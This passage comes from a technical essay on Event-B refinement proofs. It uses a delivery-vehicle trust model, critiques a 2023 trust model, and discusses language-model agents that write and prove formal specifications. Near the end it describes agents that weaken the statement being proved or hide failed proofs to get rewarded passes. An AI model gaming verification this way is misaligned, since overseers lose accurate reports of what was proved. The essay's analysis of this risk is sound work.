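there are x and a' with   guard_a(x, a),  step_a(x, a, a')  and  J(a', c')
```

In words, whenever the detailed machine takes a step, the abstract machine could have taken a matching one, and the gluing invariant still links the two states afterwards. "There are x and a'" is awkward to prove automatically because the proof has to supply values for x and a'. Event-B therefore lets the modeller specify them in the model as *witnesses*, though the modeller also has to prove that a value fitting each witness exists. The original obligation then splits into three.

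*Guard strengthening* requires that whenever the detailed event may happen, the abstract event may happen too. For *trust*, the modeller has to derive (v, t) ∈ able from cost(t) ≤ charge(v). The gluing invariant provides this implication. Without it, nothing connects the two formulas, so the proof cannot go through.

For *drive*, the witness is the set of abilities that this particular drive uses up:

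```
L = all pairs (v, t) with  charge(v) − d < cost(t) ≤ charge(v)
```

Every task in this set was feasible before the drive, so L ⊆ able, as the guard of *lose* requires. If the drive is too short to make any task infeasible, L is empty, which the guard also permits.

*Simulation* requires the detailed action to produce a result that the abstract action allows. The battery machine withdraws trust from every task that needs more than the new charge, whereas *lose* withdraws it only from the tasks in L. The two sets differ by the tasks that already needed more charge than the vehicle had before the drive. But *backed* and *glue* imply that nobody trusted the vehicle with those tasks, so both events leave the same triples.

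Finally, the step must preserve the gluing invariant. It does, because removing L from able leaves, for this vehicle, exactly the tasks that need at most charge(v) − d. The new invariant *range* also needs its own preservation proofs, and for *drive* the proof is the battery arithmetic from the earlier one-vehicle machine.

*Recharge* adds one more type of obligation, because its result is open. The driver may unplug early, so the new charge can be anything from the old level to full. *Feasibility* means that such an action must always have at least one possible result:

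```
I(c),  guard(y, c)   ⊢   there is a c' with step(y, c, c')
```

The obligation holds because the old charge is never above capacity. If the modeller had required the new charge to be strictly higher than the old one, the obligation would fail for a full battery.

The batteries start full, so they hold enough charge for any task, and in the matching abstract state *able* contains every pair. The abstract initialisation allows *able* to be any set of pairs, including the full set.

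Failed refinement proofs can reveal mistakes. *Event-based Formalization of Safety-critical Operating System Standards* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2015) models ARINC 653, a standard for operating systems in aircraft. The standard describes its services twice, once in ordinary language and once in more detailed pseudo-code, and Zhao and colleagues tried to prove that a model of the pseudo-code refines a model of the ordinary-language description. One simulation proof failed because the pseudo-code for receiving a message never removes the message from its buffer, so the buffer might always stay full. They found three errors of this kind, as well as three places where the more abstract ordinary-language description needed correcting because its account of how processes change state was incomplete.

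### Second refinement: commitments that reserve charge

When the vehicle had 62 units of charge, the customer trusted it with the grocery run and with the medicine run, although the two together need 95. The invariant still held because, like the definition of actual trust, it applies to each triple separately. The second refinement adds commitments, each of which reserves the charge its task needs.

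```
VARIABLES  charge, trusted,
           committed     a set of triples (person, vehicle, task)
           reserved(v)   for each vehicle

INVARIANTS total:     reserved(v) = sum of cost(t) over all (p, v, t) ∈ committed
           covered:   reserved(v) ≤ charge(v)
           promised:  trusted ⊆ committed

EVENTS
  initialisation:  as before, with committed := ∅ and reserved(v) := 0

  commit    new:            any p, v, t
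                            when (p, v, t) ∉ committed
                                 and cost(t) ≤ charge(v) − reserved(v)
                            then committed := committed ∪ {(p, v, t)}
                                 reserved(v) := reserved(v) + cost(t)

  trust     refines trust:  any p, v, t  when (p, v, t) ∈ committed
                            then trusted := trusted ∪ {(p, v, t)}

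  drive     refines drive:  any v, d  when 1 ≤ d ≤ charge(v) − reserved(v)
                            then charge(v) := charge(v) − d

  deliver   refines drive:  any p, v, t  when (p, v, t) ∈ committed
                            then charge(v)   := charge(v) − cost(t)
                                 reserved(v) := reserved(v) − cost(t)
                                 committed   := committed \ {(p, v, t)}
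                                 trusted     := trusted \ {(p, v, t)}

  recharge  as before
```

Starting again from 62 units, the vehicle commits to the grocery run. That reserves 40 units and leaves 22 free, so it can't also commit to the pharmacy run, and the customer can't trust it with the medicine. The drive of 10 is still possible and leaves 52 units, 12 of them free. The drive of 15 is then impossible because its guard is false, so the customer can keep trusting the vehicle with the grocery run.

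Working backwards from *covered* shows that the guard of *drive* must limit d to at most charge(v) − reserved(v). Kobayashi, Bondu and Ishikawa (2024) used the same method to find a much less obvious condition in *Formal Modelling of Safety Architecture for Responsibility-Aware Autonomous Vehicle via Event-B Refinement*. Their car has to stop at a target on the hard shoulder, and a simple backup controller takes over from the main one when the remaining distance might become too short for comfortable braking. By trying to prove that the invariant still holds, they found that the main controller may keep control only if the car would still be safe after two more control cycles at full acceleration.

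This is the stronger guard that was wrong for the abstract machine. It is reasonable here because a controller can refuse a trip, though it can't refuse cold weather. In the battery machine, an unexpected loss of 15 units could count as a drive, which would end trust. In the commitment machine, every loss of charge must be either a delivery or a drive on free charge. The guarantee is stronger, but it now depends on the assumption that nothing else drains the reserve.

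**Trust.** The new guard mentions only the commitment, and the modeller has to prove that the old guard follows from it. The task's cost is part of the total reserved, and the total is at most the charge, so:

```
cost(t)  ≤  reserved(v)  ≤  charge(v)
```

This proof uses only the fact that each committed task needs no more than reserved(v), but that fact cannot replace *total* as the invariant. It is true in every state the machine reaches, but *deliver* makes it unprovable. Suppose the vehicle has committed to both runs and has 60 units reserved. The simpler invariant is true because each run needs less than 60. After the grocery run, only 20 units are reserved, and the pharmacy run needs 55. The machine never reaches that starting state, since committing to both runs always reserves 95 units, but the proof obligation covers every state that the invariants permit. Completing the proof therefore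 requires a stronger invariant that excludes the impossible state, such as *total*.

*Commit* is a new event with no counterpart in the abstract machines. A new event must refine *skip*, the event that does nothing, so it cannot change the variables it shares with the machine above. *Commit* changes neither charge nor trusted, so it meets this requirement.

New events raise another worry. If they could go on forever, the machine might never get round to anything the abstract machine describes. To rule this out, the modeller names a *variant*, an expression V that is always a natural number and that every new event makes smaller:

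```
J(a, c),  guard_c(y, c),  step_c(y, c, c')   ⊢   V(c) is a natural number  and  V(c') < V(c)
```

Here V is the total free charge, charge(v) − reserved(v), over a finite fleet. *Covered* keeps V from going below zero, and each commitment lowers it by at least 1. In the example it falls from 62 to 22. This shows that the vehicle can't make commitments forever without doing anything else, but nothing in the machine guarantees that *deliver* will happen.

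Suppose the modeller also wants a new event *cancel*, which frees a reservation before anybody relies on it. No variant can decrease with both events, because committing and then cancelling returns the machine to its starting state, and so returns the variant to its starting value. Abrial and colleagues present the variant proof as optional, so one solution is to keep *cancel* and give up the claim that new events always come to an end.

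Modellers can also postpone the proof by marking an event as *anticipated*, which commits them to supplying the variant in a later refinement. Pereverzeva, Troubitsyna and Laibinis (2012), in *Development of Fault Tolerant MAS with Cooperative Error Recovery by Refinement*, did this for a team of cleaning robots. Their abstract machine has a single event that may or may not finish the cleaning. Two refinements divide the territory into zones and then into sectors, and the third adds the robots and the base stations that direct them. Only then could they give a variant, which is the number of sectors still to clean plus the number of robots attached to a base station.

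In the battery machine, *drive* also withdraws trust from tasks that now need more energy than the battery has left. The new version doesn't change *trusted*. To prove simulation, the modeller shows that no task needs its trust withdrawn. Every trusted task is also a committed one, so it needs at most reserved(v), and the guard keeps at least that much energy in the battery.

**Deliver.** A delivery is a drive of length cost(t), so the witness is d = cost(t). The simulation proof fails because the two machines can disagree about trust after a delivery. A full vehicle has 60 units left after the grocery run. In the battery machine, the customer still trusts it with groceries, because another run needs only 40, whereas *deliver* removes the triple because the job is done. The machines agree if the vehicle starts with 62 units, because the run leaves 22, too little for another one, and both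 end the customer's trust.

Both machines behave sensibly, but the battery machine is too specific. It says exactly which triples a drive removes, when all that *backed* needs is that the drive removes at least those. So the modeller goes back and loosens *lose* and *drive* in the two upper machines. In *drive*, for example, the action becomes:

```
trusted := any subset of the triples that the old version would have kept
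```

The earlier proofs still hold, since a smaller set of trusted triples can't violate *backed*. The open choice adds a feasibility obligation to each event, and both are trivial because every set is a subset of itself. After the change, *deliver* is a correct refinement. Going back to change an abstract machine like this is normal, and Abrial and colleagues designed their tool expecting modellers to do it about as often as they change refinements.

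### Why the trust property carries over

The modeller proved the property *backed* for a machine without a battery, and a translated version of it holds for the machines with one. This follows by induction on the number of events that have happened, and the same argument works for any pair of machines whose refinement obligations have been proved.

We need to prove that for every state c the detailed machine can reach, the abstract machine can reach a state a such that J(a, c) is true.

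```
START   The detailed machine starts in a state c.
        By the initialisation obligation, the abstract machine can start
        in a state a with J(a, c).

STEP    Suppose c has a reachable partner a, and the detailed machine
        moves from c to c'.

        1. a is reachable, so I(a) is true. This follows from initialisation
           and invariant preservation in the abstract machine.
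        2. I(a), J(a, c) and the detailed step are the hypotheses of the
           refinement obligation. So there is a state a' with J(a', c') that
           the abstract machine can move to from a.
           If the event is new, a' is a itself.
        3. Either way, the abstract machine can reach a', so c' has a
           reachable partner.
```

Every reachable detailed state therefore has a partner in which the abstract invariant is true, and the gluing invariant expresses that fact in terms of the detailed state. If the customer trusts the vehicle with a task in a reachable state of the battery machine, the triple is also in the partner state, because both machines share the variable *trusted*. In the partner state, *backed* implies that (v, t) ∈ able, and *glue* turns this into cost(t) ≤ charge(v), so the customer never trusts the vehicle with a task that needs more charge than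 its battery holds.

The same argument shows that the commitment machine inherits the property from the battery machine, and it can be repeated for each refinement the modeller adds. The commitment machine also has its own invariant. Since every trusted task is a committed one, the tasks that people trust a vehicle with together require no more charge than it has. The two runs at 62 units violated this property.

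This step-by-step matching is usually called *forward simulation*, the term *Towards a Formalism-Based Toolkit for Automotive Applications* (2013) uses for the link between Event-B machines. *Modelling an Aircraft Landing System in Event-B (Full Report)* (2014) adds a condition that the induction doesn't need, *relative deadlock freedom*, which requires that the refinement not deadlock where the abstract machine could continue. The vehicle machines satisfy it because recharging is always possible.

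The translation is only as good as the gluing invariant. The guard proof for *trust* uses just one half of *glue*: if cost(t) ≤ charge(v), then the vehicle is able to do the task. A modeller who starts from that failed proof might well write down only this half. Abrial and colleagues do in fact turn a failed guard proof about their building directly into a gluing invariant. (It does no harm in their example, since a second invariant of the same kind and the rule that nobody is both inside and outside supply the other half.)

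For the vehicle, that half of *glue* would not be enough. With it alone, the modeller could delete the line in the battery machine's *drive* that withdraws trust, choose the empty set as the witness for L, and still prove every obligation. The abstract set *able* would then never shrink. After driving 25 units, the vehicle would have 37 left, and the customer would still trust it with both runs. The invariant *backed* would still hold, but *able* would no longer reflect the battery's charge. The other half of *glue*, that an able vehicle has enough charge, ties the inherited invariant to the battery.

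The induction considers one arbitrary event in one arbitrary state, so a fleet of a hundred vehicles takes no more proof than a fleet of two. The same is not true of checking the states one by one. Zhao and colleagues also tried ProB, which explores an Event-B model's states automatically, but it could handle only the first two levels of their model.

### What Rodin proves and what people prove

Rodin is the standard tool for Event-B. It generates the obligations from the text of the model and tries to prove them in the background after each change. The label of an obligation shows where it came from. For example, *drive/covered/INV* is the obligation that *drive* preserves the invariant *covered*. The Event-B wiki's *Proof Obligation Names* lists the other endings, such as GRD for guard strengthening, SIM for simulation and VAR for a decreasing variant. The induction above depends on the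 tool generating the right formulas. The Rodin Handbook's *The Proof Obligation Generator (2005)* points to a technical report in which Stefan Hallerstede justifies those formulas.

An obligation that Rodin leaves unproved may be false, like the one for the original *lose*, or it may be true but beyond the automatic provers. Hoang gives a small example of the second case, in which an event runs when x is 1 or 2 and sets x to y + 1. The goal is to show that y + 1 is a natural number, and one of the invariants says that y is a natural number whenever x is not 0. The proof is obvious to a person, but Rodin at the time didn't find it because it hadn't selected that invariant among the hypotheses for its provers. Once a person selects it, a prover completes the proof. Much interactive proof consists of small steps such as choosing the relevant hypotheses, adding an intermediate fact, or splitting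 the proof into cases.

In the vehicle model, the provers would probably prove nearly everything about single charges and costs, which is simple arithmetic on whole numbers. They are more likely to need help with the invariant *total*, because Event-B's basic notation has no summation sign. The modeller has to define the sum by axioms and prove that no term in a sum of positive numbers is larger than the sum.

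The cleaning robots are the best indication of how much proof work a multi-agent system takes. Pereverzeva and colleagues refined their model six times and proved more than 230 obligations. Rodin discharged about 80% of them automatically, and the team proved the remaining 46 or so by hand in Rodin's interactive prover. The robots work without people, and the team assumed that messages always arrive and that the last working robot and the last working base station never fail.

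The operating-system model of Zhao and colleagues is much larger but has a similar ratio. Rodin and the provers connected to it discharged 1,491 of the 1,791 obligations (83%) automatically, leaving 300. The automatic share varied a lot between levels of the model. It was 98% at one level and 62% at the level that introduced communication between processes.

Modelling choices can reduce the share of obligations proved automatically to zero. Kobayashi and colleagues described positions and speeds with real numbers, which required an extension of the Event-B language. Rodin's automatic provers were weak on the extended language, so the researchers had to discharge every obligation by hand. Modelling battery charge in whole units avoids this problem, though the modeller must then round up every amount of charge used.

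People also have to maintain these proofs. According to Hoang, a change to the model more often invalidates an interactive proof than an automatic one. To limit this, Rodin records which hypotheses each proof used and keeps the proof if neither they nor the goal has changed. Loosening *drive* so that it may withdraw more trust would therefore invalidate the proofs about *trusted*, but not the ones about the charge.

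The percentages count formulas rather than hours, so they leave out the work of finding *total*, both halves of *glue*, the witness for L and the variant, which the modeller must supply before Rodin has anything to prove. They also leave out deciding what to do when a proof fails. Rodin would have accepted either repair of *lose*, so choosing the right one required knowing how batteries behave.

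## Checking that a finished proof says something

Suppose the modeller mistypes the guard of the delivery event, so that a delivery needs 200 units of charge when the battery holds at most 100. The vehicle can then never deliver, but Rodin will still prove that every delivery leaves the charge between zero and full. It would prove the same if the event set the charge to minus 500, because the hypotheses charge ≥ 200 and charge ≤ 100 contradict each other and anything follows from a contradiction. Such a proof is *vacuous*, meaning that it is valid but the statement it proves would hold whatever the system did.

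*The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026), a post for the verification company Runtime Verification, describes how a theorem can be "true and useless". Its conclusion may be too weak, nothing may satisfy its hypotheses, or an invariant may hold only because the system never reaches the interesting state. The trust model that Salehi Fathabadi and Yazdanpanah published in 2023 has an example of each.

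### The 2023 model as printed

Salehi Fathabadi and Yazdanpanah say that they had no room for the full model, that they use the simplest definition of trust, and that the work is an initial step. The submitted manuscript and the published version differ in wording and references but have the same types, event and refined invariant. Neither can be exactly the file that Rodin checked, because the machine uses a set called *tasks* while the context declares only one called *TASKS*. That file may therefore not contain some of the faults in the printed formulas.

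With two of the variables shortened to *able* and *trusted*, the printed model comes to this:

```
AXIOM       axm3:  every agent is a trustor or a trustee, and nobody is both

VARIABLES   able          function from groups of trustees to tasks        (inv1)
            trusted       function from trustors to pairs (j, t) in able   (inv2)
            knowledge     set of pairs (trustor, trustee)
            commitments   TRUE or FALSE for each triple in trusted

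INVARIANTS
  inv3           for every trustor i and group of trustees j:
                 if i trusts anybody, then i ∉ j
  inv4 abstract  for every trustor i and task t:
                 there is a non-empty group of trustees j
  inv4 refined   for every trustor i and task t:
                 there is a non-empty group of trustees j such that
                 (j, t) ∈ able,  i knows the abilities of everyone in j,
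                 commitments(i, j, t) = TRUE  and  (i, j, t) ∈ trusted

EVENT trust:  any i, j, t  when
  grd1  i is a trustor              grd5  i ∉ j
  grd2  j is a group of trustees    grd6  j ≠ ∅
  grd3  t is a task                 grd7  i knows the abilities of everyone in j
  grd4  (j, t) ∈ able               grd8  commitments(i, j, t) = TRUE
  then  trusted := trusted ∪ {(i, j, t)}
```

The ability layer has the first six guards. The knowledge layer adds grd7, and the commitment layer adds grd8.

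The invariant inv3 is meant to ensure that no agent trusts itself. It follows from the axiom alone, because if i is a trustor, j contains only trustees, and nobody is both, then i can't be in j. The variable *trusted* appears only in the condition that i trusts somebody, and the proof never uses that condition. A modeller could replace the event with one that makes every person trust every vehicle with everything, and inv3 would still be true. The axiom also rules out more than self-trust. The model can't represent a vehicle that relies on the customer to be at the door, because that vehicle would have to be both a trustor and a trustee.

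Salehi Fathabadi and Yazdanpanah call their other property the avoidance of "trust deadlock". Its abstract form introduces a trustor i and a task t but never uses them. It requires only that some non-empty group of trustees exists, with no condition on ability or trust. No event can change whether such a group exists, so grd6 isn't needed to preserve the invariant, though a comment in the model gives that as its purpose. The invariant also can't be proved from the printed axioms, because they allow every agent to be a trustor. The existence of at least one trustee is an assumption about the world, so it belongs in the context as an axiom.

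Salehi Fathabadi and Yazdanpanah report that Rodin discharged the obligations for both properties automatically. This is to be expected and provides no evidence about the event.

### Invariants that contradict each other

The refined form of inv4 has the opposite problem. It requires every trustor to trust some able, known and committed group with every task, in every state, including the initial one. A customer who wants nothing must still trust some vehicle with groceries and some vehicle with medicine.

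This clashes with inv2, which uses the same arrow as inv1, and a comment in the paper explains that arrow as a function. A function gives each trustor at most one partner:

```
refined inv4 for groceries:   (customer, j₁, groceries) ∈ trusted
refined inv4 for medicine:    (customer, j₂, medicine)  ∈ trusted
inv2, if it is a function:    (j₁, groceries) = (j₂, medicine)
```

The last line is false because groceries and medicine are different. With a single trustor and two tasks, no state satisfies the invariants, whether the function is partial (some trustors have no partner) or total (every trustor has one).

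The arrow in inv2 may be a misprint, because the surrounding text calls trust a relation, which could hold many pairs for each trustor. Reading it as a misprint is also more charitable, because if inv2 required a function, the event would violate it in the most abstract machine as soon as a customer who already trusted one vehicle came to trust a second.

Even so, two tasks and one vehicle are enough for inv1 to make the model inconsistent, whichever way one reads inv2. This invariant makes *able* a function, so each group of trustees can do only one task. The model therefore can't represent the vehicle with 62 units, which could do either the grocery run or the pharmacy run. If that is the only vehicle, refined inv4 requires it to be able to do both tasks, which inv1 forbids.

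Rodin wouldn't necessarily report a problem. The context leaves the number of tasks open, and the invariants are satisfiable with one task. If someone adds an axiom that there are two tasks and one vehicle, the hypotheses of every invariant-preservation obligation become contradictory, so every such obligation is provable, even for an absurd event. Only the initialisation obligation would fail, and the paper doesn't include an initialisation.

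### An event that cannot add trust

The variable *commitments* has a value only for triples that are already in *trusted*. The guard grd8 requires that value to be TRUE, so it can hold only for those triples. The action then adds a triple to *trusted* that is already there, which changes nothing, so the customer can never come to trust a vehicle she didn't already trust.

Salehi Fathabadi and Yazdanpanah write that grd7 and grd8 preserve the refined inv4 and that obligations fail without them. The printed formulas don't support this for inv4. The event only adds triples to *trusted* and changes no other variable, so a group that satisfied inv4 before the event still satisfies it afterwards, with or without the two guards. Removing grd8 does break another obligation, because *commitments* must have a value for every trusted triple and the event would add a triple without one. With grd8, that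 obligation holds because the event can never add a triple.

The remaining gap is that the model can keep trust on record after the knowledge or commitment behind it is gone. For ability, inv2 prevents this by requiring every trusted pair to be in *able*. An event that removed an ability would also have to withdraw the trust, as in the sound vehicle model with its invariant *backed*. No invariant does the same for knowledge or commitment. Suppose two vehicles can both bring groceries, the customer trusts both, and the operator of one cancels. The vehicle that is still coming satisfies refined inv4, so the model may continue to record that she trusts the cancelled one. The type of *commitments* even allows this, since a trusted triple may have the value FALSE.

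A fuller version of the model could close this gap with another invariant. It couldn't repair the contradiction that way, because extra invariants only exclude more states, and no additional event would enable this one to add a triple. The repair has to change the types. *Able* and *trusted* should be relations, and *commitments* should have a value for every possible triple. Then the modeller can replace inv4 with the property that customers probably care about:

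```
if (i, j, t) ∈ trusted, then
   (j, t) ∈ able,
   i knows the abilities of everyone in j,
   and commitments(i, j, t) = TRUE
```

This is true when nobody trusts anybody, so the machine can start with an empty list. Guards grd4, grd7 and grd8 now protect this condition, and an event that cancels a commitment has to withdraw the trust that depended on that commitment. But the condition does not guarantee that a customer will find a vehicle, which was the point of avoiding trust deadlock.

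### Tests that anyone can run

None of these faults takes much theory to find. The simplest test is to delete a guard and run the proofs again. If they all still go through, the guard contributes to no stated property. Here is the result for each guard of the printed event, worked out by hand in the layer that introduces it, with inv2 read as a relation:

| Guard deleted | Obligation that becomes false |
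| --- | --- |
| grd1, i is a trustor | the type of *trusted* (inv2) |
| grd2 and grd3, j is a group of trustees and t is a task | none, because grd4 implies both |
| grd4, the group is able to do the task | the type of *trusted* (inv2) |
| grd5, i is not in j | none, because the axiom implies it |
| grd6, j is not empty | none |
| grd7, i knows the group's abilities | none |
| grd8, the group is committed | the type of *commitments* |

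A redundant guard like grd2 is harmless. The result for grd7 is more worrying, because the whole knowledge layer exists to add that condition and no property printed in the paper depends on it. Either the full model contains an invariant that the paper omits, or the layer proves nothing about knowledge. In the vehicle model with reservations, by contrast, deleting the charge condition from *commit* breaks the invariant that the reserved charge never exceeds the actual charge.

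For each event, the modeller should also look for a reachable state in which the event happens and changes something. ProB can search for one in a small instance. The delivery that needs 200 units fails this test because it can't happen in any reachable state. The 2023 event can happen whenever the triple is already there, but it then changes nothing, so checking only that each event can happen would miss the problem.

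Checking for contradictions requires a different search, for a single state that satisfies all the axioms and invariants. If the axioms are consistent, proving the initialisation obligation also shows that such a state exists.

A small instance with named elements often exposes more problems than any of these. One such instance has a customer, a neighbour, one vehicle, and the tasks "groceries" and "medicine". The two tasks expose the clash with inv1. The neighbour exposes another clash, because refined inv4 requires a non-empty group of vehicles whose abilities he fully knows, and he has never heard of the delivery company or its vehicle. Salehi Fathabadi and Yazdanpanah use an agent like the neighbour to illustrate their knowledge layer, so their example violates their invariant in a world with one vehicle. An instance with only one person and one task would not reveal these problems.

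Finally, one can try to prove an invariant from the axioms alone. If that works, as it does for inv3, the invariant is a fact about the constants and the machine's behaviour has nothing to do with it. (It may still be worth writing down, as a theorem.)

These tests check for properties that are empty or impossible. They can't detect that a property is missing because nobody thought of it, so a model with a meaningful invariant about batteries would pass them all even if its vehicles went to the wrong address.

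### When a language model writes the model

Tests of this kind matter more now that language models write Event-B as well as people do, or at least much faster. *Event-B Agent* takes requirements in English, plans a series of refinements, writes the machines and repairs them until the proofs go through or it runs out of attempts. Its definition of "correct by construction" has two parts:

```
Correct(M)  =  every requirement is covered in M
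               and every proof obligation of M is discharged
```

A requirement counts as covered if it appears in the model as an invariant, variant, axiom or event. The abstract layer of the 2023 model covers both of its stated properties by this definition, since both appear as invariants. Rodin also discharged both obligations. But an invariant counts even if it excludes nothing. An axiom also counts, although the model then assumes the requirement instead of guaranteeing it.

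The evaluation used 27 systems with an average of 182 obligations each, many of them textbook examples collected by Abrial. All the methods ran on GPT-5, a model from August 2025, so they would probably do better with a newer model.

| Method | Obligations discharged | Requirements covered | Requirements fulfilled |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Language model with automatic provers | 89.20% | 92.50% | 68.96% |
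| Cursor, a general coding agent | 90.07% | 89.28% | 68.86% |
| PAT-Agent, built for model checking | 95.56% | 92.05% | 75.78% |
| Event-B Agent | 97.86% | 97.13% | 93.79% |

A requirement is fulfilled if it is covered and all its own obligations are discharged. The discharge rate in the first column isn't enough by itself, since PAT-Agent left only about 4% of obligations open but fulfilled only three-quarters of the requirements. The paper warns that a system can inflate this rate by leaving out the difficult requirements. Event-B Agent left about four obligations open per system on average, and a single open obligation makes a model incorrect under the definition. It discharged 92.56% of refinement obligations overall and 82.13% on the nine most complex systems. The coverage and fulfilment figures assume that whatever a machine establishes carries over to its refinements, so the open refinement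 obligations make those figures approximate.

The two requirement measures also depend on labels from the language model, which labels each invariant it writes with the requirement the invariant is supposed to represent. The researchers corrected labels in the wrong format by hand, but a correctly formatted label on an empty invariant would still count.

The paper's example of a model that passes for the wrong reason is a search for the smallest value in a list. PAT-Agent's version keeps two numbers, the current value and the best value so far, and starts both at 3. Later events only copy the current value into the best value, so both stay at 3. The search may stop only when the best value equals the true minimum. It can therefore stop only if the minimum is 3, and then its answer is right. The model checker found no error. A list whose smallest value is 5 would have exposed the fault, because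 the search could never stop.

Event-B Agent avoids this mistake by proving the result for any list, but some of its repairs need checking. If the prover cannot derive x = y from f(x) = f(y), one rule suggests adding, "if suitable", an axiom that f(x) = f(y) implies x = y. Applied to energy use, that axiom would assume that two tasks needing the same charge are the same task. The proof would go through, but adding a second task that needs 40 units would make the model contradictory. The tool replays all its proofs after each change to the model, and it uses ProB, which can check whether axioms are consistent. These checks protect against invalid proofs and should catch some contradictions, though neither would detect an axiom that is consistent but false of real deliveries.

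Of the repair steps that helped to discharge an obligation, 38% changed the model and another 19% changed both the model and the proof. In over half of these steps, therefore, the tool proved a statement about a slightly different system from the one it started with. Many such changes are legitimate. In the minimum search, for example, the tool added the guard 1 ≤ i to an event that increases i by one, which made an invariant about the case i = 1 vacuously true after the event. This was acceptable because the requirement concerned only the starting values, but judging that took knowledge of what the requirement was for.

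### Contracts for circuits and compiled code

*Formally-Verifiable and Human-Interpretable RTL Generation with LLM-Guided Stepwise Refinement* (Li, Mandell and Pan, 2026) uses refinement to design digital circuits. A language model translates an English description into a formal contract and then proposes one design decision at a time, such as an invariant or a division into cases. The program verifier Dafny has to prove each decision's side conditions before the software applies it, much as in the rule-based method of Runge and colleagues. A bad proposal therefore wastes time but can't get into the design.

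The contract has no such protection, so Li and colleagues test it before the refinement starts. Dafny checks that the contract's clauses are consistent and that they constrain every output and register. Another language model translates the contract back into English and compares the result with the original. An engineer may then review and amend the contract. These checks would catch some of the faults in the 2023 trust model, in particular the contradictory invariants.

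Li and colleagues' running example shows what such checks can miss. The circuit holds two positive numbers in registers and should compute their greatest common divisor. The contract requires that this divisor never changes, so a circuit that never changes either register satisfies it. Li and colleagues left progress out of the contract to keep the example short, and they establish it separately by requiring the sum of the two numbers to shrink until the numbers are equal.

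Li and colleagues also found defects in 26 of the 236 benchmark problems they used. In nine of these, the English description specifies one behaviour and the official test checks for another. From the English alone, the tool produced five designs for each of the nine, and none passed the official test, which is the right outcome. When Li and colleagues amended the descriptions to match the tests, designs for six of the nine passed. The proofs were as sound as before, but they now certified behaviour that contradicted the original request. The first limitation the paper lists is that engineers must validate the contracts.

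Much larger proofs exist for ordinary software. *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (Anthropic, October 2026) describes a project with the verification company Theorem in which Anthropic's language model Claude proved security properties in the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries and found bugs that had gone undetected for years. *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026) reports that the libraries come from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project for *fuzzing*, which means running a program on huge numbers of generated inputs to see whether it fails.

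The specifications came from the existing fuzz tests, according to РБК-Украина's news report *Скрытые ошибки в ПО*. For 239 library entry points that the tests had tried with many inputs, Claude proved that no input allowed by the stated conditions causes a failure, and the proof checker Rocq checked the proofs. One of the bugs, in an image decoder, appears only with about 64 megabytes of input and over two gigabytes of memory, so a fuzzer is unlikely to find it. The guarantees apply to single-threaded programs for RISC-V processors in a modelled version of Linux, and only to the properties and inputs that each proof states, under its stated assumptions.

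"It doesn't fail" is a convenient property because it is nearly the same for every library and few people would dispute it. It is also weak, since a decoder that returned a blank image for every file would satisfy it. The equivalent property for the delivery vehicle is that its battery charge never falls below zero. No existing fuzz test would provide a specification of when a customer should trust the vehicle.

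### What cheap proof changes

Proof used to be the expensive part. Inc. Russia reports that an AI tool verified the protocol of the messaging app Signal in half a day for under $500, work that had earlier taken three specialists five months. In mathematics, Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) describes how Claude wrote 13 million lines of machine-checked proof in 11 days. If proof becomes similarly fast and cheap in Event-B, the 20% or so of obligations that people have had to prove by hand would no longer be much of an obstacle.

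Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, argues that it doesn't matter if a language model invents nonsense when writing a proof, because a small proof checker rejects every invalid proof and makes the model try again. Checkers can have bugs too, but people can compare the results of several independent ones, as Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* describes for the proof language Lean. In November 2026, an Anthropic mathematician released a 17-million-line Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis. The organisations behind Lean and its mathematical library certified "both the statement and the proof", according to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Checking the statement was a separate job, and an unusually easy one, because mathematicians have known for well over a century what the hypothesis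 is.

Kleppmann's argument applies to proofs, but a checker cannot reject a valid proof of the wrong statement. Tolmach and Klaus give an example from the FaithformBench benchmark, in which researchers gave a language model the deliberately false step "if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51" (the correct value is 45). The model translated it into Lean with x as a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, so the hypothesis is never true and the false claim can be proved. Tolmach and Klaus also cite a system that translates graduate-level mathematics. Lean accepted 89.5% of its translations, but only 60.5% were faithful to the original. Their company sells formal verification, so they have an interest in specification being seen as difficult, but the figures come from other people's research.

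A language model can misrepresent a system as easily as it can misstate a theorem. In another benchmark, Claude had to write a specification of one program's implementation of Raft, a protocol that keeps several computers in agreement. It produced more or less the specification in the appendix of the original Raft paper, which passed every check but had little to do with the program. Across leading language models, such specifications scored close to 100% on syntax but about 46% on agreement with the code.

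An experiment by Anthropic gives some idea of how much depends on having the right property. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (2026) reports on 21 known bugs in which software breaks a rule it should follow. Claude looked for them by writing informal correctness proofs, which no checker verified. It found eight when it had to work out the rule from the code, and all 21 when researchers supplied the rule. The trials used the same code and language model and differed only in whether the rule was supplied, though the comparison exaggerates the effect somewhat because a rule chosen with the bug in mind also hints at where to look.

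Automated proof also makes it much easier to test for vacuity. A modeller who has proved 46 obligations by hand won't want to repeat the work for every guard she deletes, but a program can do it overnight. The program can also try to prove the property for a deliberately broken system, such as a vehicle that never moves or an app that records trust at random. If it succeeds, the property is too weak. In the 2023 model, inv3 and the abstract inv4 would both fail this test within seconds.

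An agent that repairs the model until every proof passes can also remove evidence of errors before anyone sees it. People used to see failed proofs and learn from them. Zhao and colleagues, for example, found errors in an aircraft standard because a simulation proof failed. Tolmach and Klaus point out that an agent rewarded for finished proofs has an incentive to weaken the statement being proved. In the vehicle model, such an agent might repair *lose* with the stronger guard that the modeller rejected, and all the proofs would pass.

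So someone should at least see every change an agent makes to an invariant, a guard or an axiom, even if nobody reads the proofs. Anthropic asks for something similar with FlashProve, a prototype that proves which language model produced a given reply. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026), Anthropic doesn't promise that the paper, the Lean version and the running code all describe the same system. A person has to review the Lean statements by hand, and the release includes a visualiser to help.

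Reading a specification alone is a weak safeguard, given how badly people judged specifications in the experiments. Inc. Russia reports a warning from June Andronick and Gerwin Klein, who run the verification company Proofcraft, that specifications written by AI can give developers a false sense of security. It also helps to show the customer some of the states that the invariants allow, such as the one where she still trusts a vehicle after its operator has cancelled.

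## Which properties survive refinement

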